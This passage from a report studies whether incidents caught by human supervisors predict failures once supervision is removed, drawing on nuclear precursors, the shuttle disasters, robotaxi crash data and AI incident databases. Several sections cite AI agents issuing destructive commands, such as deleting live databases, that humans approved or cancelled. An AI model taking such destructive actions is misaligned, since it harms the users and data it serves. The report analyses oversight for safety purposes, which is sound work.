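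These scores prevent many trivial events from hiding a few serious ones. Hunter (2025) calculates in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that two of the 74 precursors at US plants between 2015 and 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would give those two less than 3% of the weight. The programme also doesn't depend entirely on what plants report. One of the ten precursors in 2024 came from an inspection finding for which the plant had filed no event report.

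The exact scores are less reliable than the ranking. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979, so there are almost no outcomes to check the scores against. The models also cover only the accident sequences that analysts put into them. Most of the NRC's plant models still lack internal fires or floods, so analysts have to estimate those risks separately. Omitting fire matters because the highest score on the NRC's list, 0.4, is for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

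No comparable model exists for AI agents in general. A nuclear plant has a fixed design and one outcome that everyone wants to prevent, whereas an agent with broad access can cause harm in ways that nobody has listed. However, a company could work out for itself the sequence of events that leads to a single well-understood failure.

Suppose an agent asks to delete a live database and the user refuses. The data would have been permanently lost only if the user had approved the request and the backups had failed. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, testers approved about 86% of them. If backups fail 5% of the time (an invented figure), this near miss had a 4.3% chance of ending in permanent loss. Without a user, the command would always run and the chance would be 5%, which is only slightly higher. The same near miss would be a much more serious warning about full autonomy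 if the user refused nearly all such requests, because removing that user would increase the risk much more.

### Extrapolating from near misses on the road

Traffic researchers can sometimes do without a model of the sequence of events that leads to a crash because they can measure how close two cars came to colliding. One common measure is the time between one car leaving a spot in an intersection and another reaching it. Three seconds is unremarkable, but half a second is alarming because the cars collide when the gap reaches zero.

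Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating the probability of events more extreme than any observed so far, such as a flood higher than any on record. Applied to traffic, it uses the distribution of very small gaps to estimate how often the gap would reach zero. Researchers choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and fit a curve to all the gaps below it. The chance that one of these near misses is a crash is then

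P(crash | near miss) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here *y* is the distance from the threshold to a crash, in this case 1.5 seconds. The scale σ describes how widely the near misses spread below the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly they become rarer as the gap shrinks. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ).

The answer is very sensitive to the shape. Take an intersection with 1,000 such near misses a year and a scale of 0.3 seconds (invented figures again):

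| Shape ξ | Expected crashes per year |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 17 |

A few hours of video rarely contain enough very close calls to tell these shapes apart.

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) tested the approach in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* by estimating right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights and comparing the results with crash records. At 7 of 12 sites, the estimate fell within the confidence interval around the recorded number of crashes. Short observation periods were a large part of the reason for the mismatches at the other sites. From a simulation, they concluded that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as four years of crash counts. That would take far less time, but matching the records at 7 of 12 sites is a weak basis for decisions about any single intersection.

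The method also assumes that crashes are near misses that went a little further, which isn't always true. A driver who cuts in closely while watching the other car may produce many small gaps and no crashes, while a driver who never sees the other car may crash without a history of small gaps. Self-driving cars can easily record these gaps. Most failures of software agents have no similar measure, because a command to delete a database, for example, either runs or doesn't.

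### When survival looks like safety

Even good records of near misses don't help if people take them as reassurance. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. Hot gas damaged the O-rings on several early flights, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and NASA and the boosters' manufacturer came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On 28 January 1986, a seal failed on the shuttle Challenger shortly after launch, and seven astronauts died.

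The 24 earlier flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had carried a 12% risk of disaster, the chance of completing all 24 safely would have been about 5%. The records also linked O-ring damage to cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found damage on only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every colder launch. Challenger launched at 36°F. Before the launch, managers had looked at the temperatures of the flights with damage, and no pattern stood out. They had left out the flights without damage, which is like studying an AI system's near misses without its exposure, meaning all the operation in which near misses could have occurred.

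NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing, and during re-entry superheated air entered the wing through the damage. Investigators found that foam had come loose on more than 80% of the missions they had pictures of. Because it had never destroyed a shuttle, NASA had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem. The Chemical Safety Board, which modelled its Texas City inquiry on the Columbia investigation, cites NASA's neglect of foam strikes as an example of how organisations oversimplify their risks.

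The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied it experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people to judge the manager of a fictional space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in every version. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same information about the odds of damage.

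People who supervise AI agents often get similar feedback. Someone who approves a risky command and suffers no harm may conclude that the command was safe. This could partly explain why experienced users of Claude Code use automatic approval more often, though they may also have learned which tasks the agent handles well.

### When minor events have been a good guide

Minor events have been most useful for predicting major accidents when the two shared a cause. Even Manuele, who wants safety managers to abandon Heinrich's ratio, accepts that frequent accidents can predict severe ones if they involve a source of high energy, such as powered vehicles or live electrical equipment. A mild shock and a fatal one can start with the same mistake and differ only by luck. For software agents, access plays a role similar to that of energy. An agent that wipes a test database because it misread which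 system it was connected to could wipe a live one the same way if its credentials allow it.

Someone also has to know which further steps would turn the minor event into a disaster. After the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactors there and at Three Mile Island, noticed that the operators had cut back the emergency cooling too early. In early 1978 he warned colleagues that the same action at a reactor running at higher power could uncover the core. The company still hadn't sent its customers new instructions when the operators at Three Mile Island made the same error.

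Finally, the share of events that gets recorded has to stay fairly steady. At Texas City, according to the refinery's own 2005 safety plan, staff weren't reporting every incident because they feared the consequences, so a fall in reports could have meant more fear instead of fewer incidents. Aviation tries to reduce this problem with a confidential reporting scheme. Automatic records avoid much of it because no one has to decide whether to report an event. The refinery's control computer had stored data from five years of startups, and in more than three-quarters of them the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of the gauge, but managers didn't review the data until after the explosion. An agent's command log can likewise capture every attempted deletion, including those that the user cancelled and forgot.

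## Driving automation as a test case

Driving is the best available test of whether incidents under supervision predict failures without it. Several companies have run similar cars first with an employee ready to take over and later with nobody at the wheel. Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure, and since 2021 companies in the United States have had to report crashes at both levels of autonomy.

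The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required the reports in Standing General Order 2021-01, issued in June 2021. The order covers Level 2 systems, whose drivers must keep watching the road, and automated driving systems, meaning Levels 3 to 5. A prototype with a safety driver (an employee who sits in the car and can take over) counts as an automated driving system if the company intends it to drive itself eventually. A robotaxi therefore stays under the same reporting rules when the company removes the safety driver.

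### What companies must report

A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Without the 30 seconds, a crash would drop out of the record whenever the driver or the software switched the system off just before impact. The other criteria depend on the type of system. These are the ones in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025:

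| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly report, but only if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

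Two otherwise identical fleets would therefore produce very different totals if one had Level 2 systems and the other had automated driving systems. Only the outcomes in the first row are suitable for comparing the two groups.

Even that comparison is unreliable. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's guide to the data, explains that some cars send their makers detailed data straight after a crash, while other makers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A company whose cars send this data can therefore look more dangerous. Companies have sometimes put a system in the wrong group, and several reports can describe the same crash. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The order therefore supplies the count of reports in the earlier equation but not the exposure, and the reporting probability varies by company.

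Outsiders also struggle to identify failure modes because companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three fields an analyst would want most: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, 2025) sorted more than 2,500 of the records into four clusters by time, place and environment. Such clusters can show where crashes happen, but two crashes on the same wet road at night may have unrelated causes.

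### Did crashes per mile fall?

Mengesha and colleagues estimated a national crash rate for automated driving systems as a demonstration of their method for monitoring AI incidents. They counted 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. That gives

537 / 57 ≈ 9.4 and 1,021 / 187 ≈ 5.5 reported crashes per million miles.

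The number of reports nearly doubled, but the number per mile fell by about 42%. Both the mileage and the report count need checking before anyone takes the lower rate as an improvement in safety.

The mileage for 2024 comes from an industry association's running totals, with straight lines drawn between them. For 2025, the researchers started from Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, which had driven about 170 million miles in all by December. They then needed Waymo's share of the industry's miles. One estimate, 49%, came from the association's total in May 2025. The other, 68%, was Waymo's share of crash reports, and using it as a share of miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as everyone else. They averaged the two resulting totals. Using either share alone changes the answer considerably:

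| Waymo's assumed share of all miles | Industry miles in 2025 | Reported crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 137 million | 7.5 |
| Average of the two totals | 187 million | 5.5 |
| 49% | 234 million | 4.4 |

The rate falls in every row, so uncertainty about Waymo's share doesn't overturn the result.

The count has a different problem, because companies also had to report minor damage until the $1,000 threshold took effect in mid-2025. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports, roughly 740 more than the researchers counted. Fleets were growing, so perhaps two-thirds of the year's miles came after the rule changed. In that case, the new rules would have had to eliminate about 63% of the reports expected in that period to explain the entire fall.

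That is a lot, but the rule change did remove a very common kind of report. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) found that in 73% of crashes in autonomous mode in California, another vehicle had hit the automated car from behind. Companies no longer have to report such a crash if the damage is $1,000 or less. The amended order also cut duplicate reports. Mengesha and colleagues estimated a probability of about 91% that harm per mile had fallen, but they allowed for an error of only about 10% in the crash counts, and the rule change could easily have had a larger effect. A fairer comparison would use only crashes with an airbag deployment or a serious injury, which companies had to report both before and after the change.

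The average also mixes cars with and without safety drivers, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the safety driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers only cars without safety drivers and compares their mix of crash types with that of human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, but it can't detect a system that has twice the human rate for every type of crash.

### Disengagements

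Crashes are rare in supervised testing, so for years people judged test fleets by how often someone had to take over. From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report these "disengagements" every year. A disengagement occurred when the technology failed and the car left autonomous mode, or when the test driver had to take control for safety. In this report's terms, many disengagements are interventions, and some are near misses.

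Companies' disengagement counts aren't comparable. Safety drivers take over whenever they are worried, often needlessly, and each team decides which takeovers to report, according to *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a post on the blog 4brad. *A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (Sinha, Vu and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which rates ranged from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile. Differences in roads and definitions are a much more likely explanation for this 15,000-fold range than differences in the quality of the cars. Tesla claimed to have had no disengagements in the first year of reports and supplied no other data, according to *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit and colleagues, 2016). The DMV wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

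A single company's trend is also ambiguous. In Google's data from 2014 to 2019, Sinha and colleagues found that the software handed back control less and less often per mile, while drivers took over slightly more often. The software may have improved, or drivers may have learned to recognise trouble and step in before the software handed back control, which could have made the software look better without improving much. Conversely, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that drivers who come to trust a car may take over less even if the system hasn't changed.

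Researchers have looked for links between disengagements and crashes, but as with Heinrich's triangle, there is no stable ratio for estimating one from the other. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an early analysis that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* describes a later one that covered 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or nearly 1,300 to one. *Exploratory Investigation of Disengagements and Crashes in Autonomous Vehicles Under Mixed Traffic* modelled disengagements and crashes together and found that software failures made a disengagement without a crash more likely. It concluded that disengaging is part of how these cars stay safe.

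None of these studies established that a company's disengagement rate predicts its later crash rate. Sinha and colleagues summarise 11 earlier papers on the California data and list no such finding. Several of those papers found that crashes rise with miles driven, because more driving gives more opportunities to crash.

Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, provide an informal test of how well disengagement rates predict driverless outcomes. Both had about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles in the two years to November 2019, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). Automotive World's *Beyond disengagements and miles* gives their latest annual rates as 0.076 for Waymo and 0.082 for Cruise. By the end of 2023, Waymo was expanding its driverless service and Cruise had lost its permit. Their disengagement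 rates gave no reason to expect such different outcomes, though a comparison of two companies after four years of further development can't prove much.

Interpreting disengagement reports, like interpreting logs of interventions on software agents, requires estimating what would have happened if the person had not intervened. A company can estimate this by simulating the few seconds after the disengagement. But the public reports described only the cause, and companies stopped filing them for cars that had moved from testing to commercial deployment.

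California abandoned the reports in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must now report miles travelled, certain system failures, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

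A fixed braking threshold is much easier to compare between companies than a driver's unease, but it may leave out useful incidents. If a car fails to predict a pedestrian's path, as the one in Tempe did, but the safety driver brakes in time, the software may never have registered a malfunction, so the company might not have to report it.

### Waymo without a safety driver

Waymo has by far the largest driverless record. It had driven 170.7 million "rider-only" miles by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Rider-only miles are those with no human driver in the car or controlling it remotely.

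*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), by the company's own researchers, compares federally reported crashes from Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. Crashes with a reported injury were 80% less frequent, and police-reported crashes 55% less frequent. A later study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims were also less frequent. Over 25.3 million miles, there were 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers in general. The reductions were nearly as large in comparison with newer cars with driver assistance. Insurance claims don't depend on a company's willingness to report its own crashes, so they provide a useful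 check on the federal data.

These studies compare Waymo with human drivers, not with Waymo's earlier supervised testing. They show that removing the safety driver turned out well, but not that anyone could have predicted this from the supervised record. Waymo (2022) described a much wider review, covering hardware, software and fleet operations, that took place before it removed safety drivers in San Francisco.

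Driverless operation exposed a problem that crash rates don't measure. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. If a safety driver had been aboard, a car that hesitated at a dark signal would have caused a short delay and perhaps one entry in a disengagement report. A careful analyst could have recognized that entry as a precursor, but a supervised fleet couldn't have shown what happens when many cars stop at once with nobody aboard to move them.

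Such stops had been happening for years. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority objected to Waymo's expansion, citing emergency calls about automated vehicles blocking traffic for minutes or hours. SFCTA's *Transportation Authority holds autonomous vehicle hearing* describes how the city compiled its own list of stops from emergency calls, calls to its non-emergency line and social media, because companies didn't have to report them. In the classification used for software agents, these were caught failures. Safety drivers had been catching nearly all of them, so the harm jumped once the drivers left.

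### Cruise's October 2023 collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. California revoked the company's driverless permits after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging. Cruise never regained the permits or resumed its robotaxi service.

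The dragging was close to a pure unattended-only failure, since supervised testing was unlikely to reveal it. Few test cars hit a pedestrian, and after a collision almost any safety driver would have kept the car from moving. The record would then have included the takeover but not what the software had been about to do. To find the problem in advance, someone would have had to ask what the car does after a collision and test it in simulation or with a dummy.

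The driverless record wasn't much more help. In September 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Driverless Cars May Already Be Safer Than Human Drivers* relayed journalist Tim Lee's analysis of 102 crash reports from Waymo and Cruise, which covered roughly 6 million driverless miles. Lee may well have been right about ordinary crashes, but a rate that combines two companies and mostly minor collisions is very weak evidence about a rare, severe failure at one of them.

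Cruise had shown signs of more general trouble before the dragging. In August 2023, days after the company won approval to expand, its cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV negotiated a 50% cut in the fleet. These incidents had no obvious failure mode in common with the dragging, but they were a good reason to slow the expansion while someone investigated. Years earlier, an article on the website of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog had described a similar mismatch between Cruise's disengagements, which had dropped to one every 5,224 miles, and state crash records, which painted a "more disconcerting picture".

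Data from supervised driving did give clear warning of another failure, rear-end collisions. Sinha and colleagues studied 259 California crashes from 2014 to 2020 and found that about 62% were of this type. They suggested that automated cars brake faster than the humans behind them can react. Most of this driving was supervised, so the pattern was visible well before large driverless fleets existed. In 2023, NHTSA investigated Cruise for inappropriate hard braking after several rear-end collisions. The agency closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise had recalled the software to fix the problem.

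This failure carried over to full autonomy because a safety driver does little to prevent it. By the time the car has braked sharply, the driver behind may already be too close. The failure was also easy to dismiss, since investigators usually blame the driver who hits the car in front. In Sinha and colleagues' data, the other party was at fault in 88% of all crashes. Sorting crashes by legal fault would have classified most of the evidence of a braking problem as the other party's mistake.

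### Tesla's supervised system and robotaxis

Tesla is the hardest case to judge, because its supervised system has driven an enormous number of miles but there is little public data on interventions. The company sells this Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), to private owners. It also began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with about a dozen cars and a human observer in the front seat of each. Within days, the cars' traffic violations had attracted NHTSA's attention, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). The violations were useful evidence about the software, since the observers evidently hadn't prevented them.

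The much larger record from private owners is less informative than its size suggests, because it omits the times an owner took over and avoided a crash. NHTSA receives reports of only the more severe Level 2 crashes, and California's disengagement reports excluded systems below Level 3.

Reported crashes have increased. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 414 crashes with an airbag deployment off the highway in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% on a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. It concluded that crashes had grown faster than miles driven. But the share of miles driven off the highway had risen from 36% to 42%, according to Tesla's reports, and city driving is harder, so the overall crash rate can rise for that reason alone. Separate rates for city and highway driving would show whether the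 system had become worse at either.

Tesla later introduced the Cybercab, which it operates as a driverless taxi. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in about two months. Without the mileage, it is unclear whether that number is high. At the 2025 average of 5.5 reported crashes per million miles, eight crashes would be normal for about 1.5 million miles. If the cars had covered only 300,000 miles (an invented figure), their crash rate would be about five times the average. Chance adds further uncertainty, since a fleet with eight crashes could plausibly have a long-run average of anywhere from about 3.5 to 16 crashes over the same distance.

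NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab in September 2026, soon after the rides began (Insider Monkey, *Tesla (TSLA)’s Driverless Cybercab Draws a Federal Safety Probe*). The investigation concerns compliance with safety standards, according to Techdirt's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026), so its opening is not evidence that the car drives badly.

Tesla's service also shows that removing the person from the car doesn't always end shared control. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, one crash report filed in 2026 describes a collision while a remote operator was in control. Motorhead counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest robotaxi reports, and argued that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4 autonomy. The service is still semi-autonomous if it depends on someone stepping in remotely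 within seconds, but it can be fully autonomous if remote staff only help a car that has already stopped safely. Either way, remote control creates its own handovers, and testing with an observer in the front seat would reveal little about them.

### How many miles without a failure are enough

Companies often point to a long run without a serious failure. Such a run puts an easily calculated upper limit on the plausible failure rate.

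Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, and every failure gets reported. The probability of seeing none in *n* miles is then e^(−λ*n*). The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1 million miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 3 per million miles, by a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but that record isn't enough to establish it.

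Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car was at least as safe, a company would need

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

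That distance seemed out of reach in 2016, but the industry as a whole has now driven it. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that automated vehicles had covered about 300 million miles by the end of 2025. The California State Assembly's paper mentions two deaths in crashes reported since 2021. With two deaths instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, which puts the upper limit at 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the human rate as 1.1 to 1.4. The observed rate for automated vehicles, about 0.7, is lower than that, but the upper limit is higher, so deaths alone don't yet show that automated vehicles are safer. The calculation also combines different companies and software versions, and includes deaths that another driver may have caused. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common.

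A clean supervised record is much weaker evidence about how safely the car drives alone, because it only puts an upper limit on the combined failure rate of the car and the safety driver. If the driver catches 95% of the car's failures, the limit for the car alone is 20 times higher, as calculated earlier. Even 275 million supervised miles without a death therefore could not rule out a rate of about 22 deaths per 100 million miles without the driver.

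California's new rules require far less driving than that. A company must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If the car completes those miles without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 11 times the industry's reported average in 2025. This limit doesn't account for crashes the safety driver prevented. The mileage requirement can expose a system that fails often, but the decision to remove the driver has to be justified mainly by other evidence. The DMV also requires a structured safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

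## What public AI incident databases and reporting laws capture

Automated cars are unusual among AI systems because their crashes must be reported and their mileage is at least roughly known. For almost every other kind of AI system, outsiders have neither mandatory reports of this kind nor a measure of use. They rely on a few public databases, which volunteers and software fill mainly from the news, and on laws that require reports of only the most serious events. Failures that a supervisor stopped would be the most useful for anticipating problems under full autonomy, but they rarely appear in either source.

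### How an event gets into a database

Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in 2018 and opened it to the public in 2020. It depends on volunteers. Someone submits a news article, court filing or social media post, and human editors decide whether it describes a distinct incident. The database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them (84%) from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors pass on articles they come across rather than searching for incidents, so the record depends heavily on what about a hundred people happen to read.

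The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor runs almost without people. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the daily groups concern AI.
2. Language models read a summary of each group and classify it as an incident, a hazard or neither.
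3. The models then classify the individual articles. If most of them point to a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from prominent outlets.
5. The same model checks whether the event matches one already in the monitor.

The software processes events from one to four days earlier and adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles will probably show up as separate events. Four days is long enough to catch most coverage of an outage, but explanations often take longer. If a company publishes the cause of an agent's failure two weeks afterwards, the monitor may count a second event and list no cause for the first. The model writes its summary when the event first enters the monitor, which may be why the entry on the Replit deletion lists a permanent loss, although Lemkin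 recovered the data.

In spring 2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It had six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but part of that gap comes from how it counts. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the two databases with a third, AIAAIC, using data from early September. It removed news events that involved no actual harm or no AI, and merged duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016, fewer than the monitor alone had listed in spring. The two hand-curated databases supplied 2,872 of them.

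Editors at AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) record details that the AI Incident Database has no field for, such as a system's name and purpose, but only paying members can see the data on harm. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by risk, cause and severity, and nobody has yet validated the sorting systematically. Because the tracker uses the database's reports, citing both for the same trend means citing the same evidence twice. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, so the database has grown by at least 140 since the spring count.

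Incidents are sometimes added to a database long after they happen. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from February to April. The largest group, with 22 entries, was scams that used faked video or audio. Seven entries involved agents or other software that failed while doing delegated work, including the Grigorev and PocketOS deletions. Several of the scams came from Croatia or Bulgaria and dated from 2023 or 2024. They were added because Atherton had been searching Balkan news for cases the database had missed. A chart of incidents by date of entry would have shown an increase in Balkan health scams that was due to one editor's search.

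### A cancelled command and six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. For example, a hypothetical agent at a small software company has the job of clearing out old test data. It issues a command that would delete the customer database, and the engineer watching it cancels the command in time.

Detection, the first filter, is easy here because the engineer noticed. If the command had failed by chance, for example because a password had expired, perhaps nobody would have known.

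Next, the engineer has to attribute the event to a failure of the agent rather than to a vague instruction. People can disagree about this even after a disaster, as TV4's reference to "the human factor" showed.

An incident passes the recording filter only if someone or something records it and the record lasts. The agent's log probably contains the command, but once the log expires, the event exists only in the engineer's memory. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage.

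Most near misses probably go unrecorded because nobody discloses them. A near miss hurts nobody, so nobody complains or sues, and customers don't notice an outage. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet, because a candid written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). They do collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, but mostly for their own use. They rarely volunteer even the incidents that did cause harm. Of 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to companies' US securities filings, the companies had reported 33. Those filings are for investors, to whom a near miss such as a cancelled command matters even less than an incident that caused harm.

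Suppose the engineer describes the near miss on a forum anyway. A database still has to capture it. The OECD monitor takes its events from news outlets, so it will miss the post unless a journalist writes about it. The AI Incident Database accepts social media posts, but one of its contributors has to see this one. (Newer trackers built for agents do search such places.)

The last filter is scope. The AI Incident Database's definition includes "near harm", and the OECD could list the near miss as a hazard, so editors would have good reason to accept the engineer's account if it ever reached them.

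The filters multiply, so even moderate losses at each stage add up to a very large one. With invented pass rates, the cancelled deletion compares with a completed one as follows:

| Filter | Cancelled deletion | Completed deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 100% |
| Attribution | 50% | 80% |
| Recording | 50% | 90% |
| Disclosure | 2% | 30% |
| Capture | 10% | 50% |
| Scope | 90% | 100% |
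| All six | 0.045% | 11% |

A completed deletion is 240 times as likely as a cancelled one to reach the database. If supervisors catch 95% of such commands, 19 deletions are cancelled for every one completed, but the database will contain about 13 completed deletions for every cancelled one. Anyone who took the database at face value would conclude that supervisors rarely stop such commands. The pass rates in this example are invented. Estimating real ones is much harder and requires other data.

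Public databases include some near misses. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) coded an early set of 100 incidents, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists 15 as near misses, 41 as harm and 44 as unclear. More recently, in February 2026, a sepsis alert reportedly generated by AI prompted a treatment that might have harmed a dialysis patient, and a clinician intervened. But somebody had to make these near misses public, and a patient in danger is more newsworthy than an engineer intervening with a keystroke.

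The same filters distort the record of actual harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to favour sudden, dramatic and novel events with vocal, English-speaking victims, and to miss slow or diffuse ones. Hoffmann (2025) adds in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that entries in the AI Incident Database follow whatever people are currently arguing about. For software agents, incident records probably over-represent deleted databases and under-represent silent defects, which may surface months later as ordinary bugs, when nobody connects them with the agent. Public databases therefore probably understate missed failures of this kind as well as caught ones.

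### Whether anyone was supervising

To compare supervised failures with unattended ones, an analyst has to know which failures were supervised. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists the basic fields of AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, and neither database has a field for autonomy. The OECD's description of the details it attaches to each event doesn't mention autonomy either, though the list is not exhaustive.

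CSET's researchers coded the level of autonomy for part of the AI Incident Database. In the early set, they rated 31 incidents "high" (no human took part in carrying out the action), 36 "medium" (a human oversaw it) and 14 "low" (the system only gave advice), and marked 10 as unclear. That makes 91 incidents, but the near-miss field covers 100, so nine apparently have no autonomy code. The level was missing or unclear for about 19 of the 100 incidents.

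A later version of the scheme, described in AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, corresponds closely to the three common arrangements for software agents:

- Level 1: the system acts with no simultaneous human oversight (unattended).
- Level 2: a person watches and can override the system in real time (monitored).
- Level 3: the system makes suggestions and a person chooses whether to go ahead (step by step).

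CSET's autonomy levels are numbered in the opposite direction from SAE's levels for cars, so combining the two can lead to mistakes. A bigger problem is that CSET applied its scheme to only nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and then stopped. Even if every one of those has an autonomy level, over 80% of the database's 1,600 incidents have none from CSET, including all the deletions by agents in 2025 and 2026.

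Allmendinger and colleagues have published a codebook that could help fill the gap. A language model uses it to identify the act that caused the harm and who stood between that act and the people harmed. The person harmed never counts as the supervisor, and a company counts as supervising only if someone reviewed each case. A model can apply these rules to thousands of incidents cheaply. But it works from news articles and database entries, and if they don't mention who was supervising, it should record "unknown".

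Searching the text for words such as "unsupervised" is a poor substitute for a dedicated field. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the AI Incident Database by keyword because it had no category for workplace incidents. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were.

These scales describe only how supervision was arranged, so the Tempe crash would count as supervised on any of them. For forecasting, an entry should also record whether the supervisor had enough time and information to step in, and whether they tried.

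### What investigators need and databases lack

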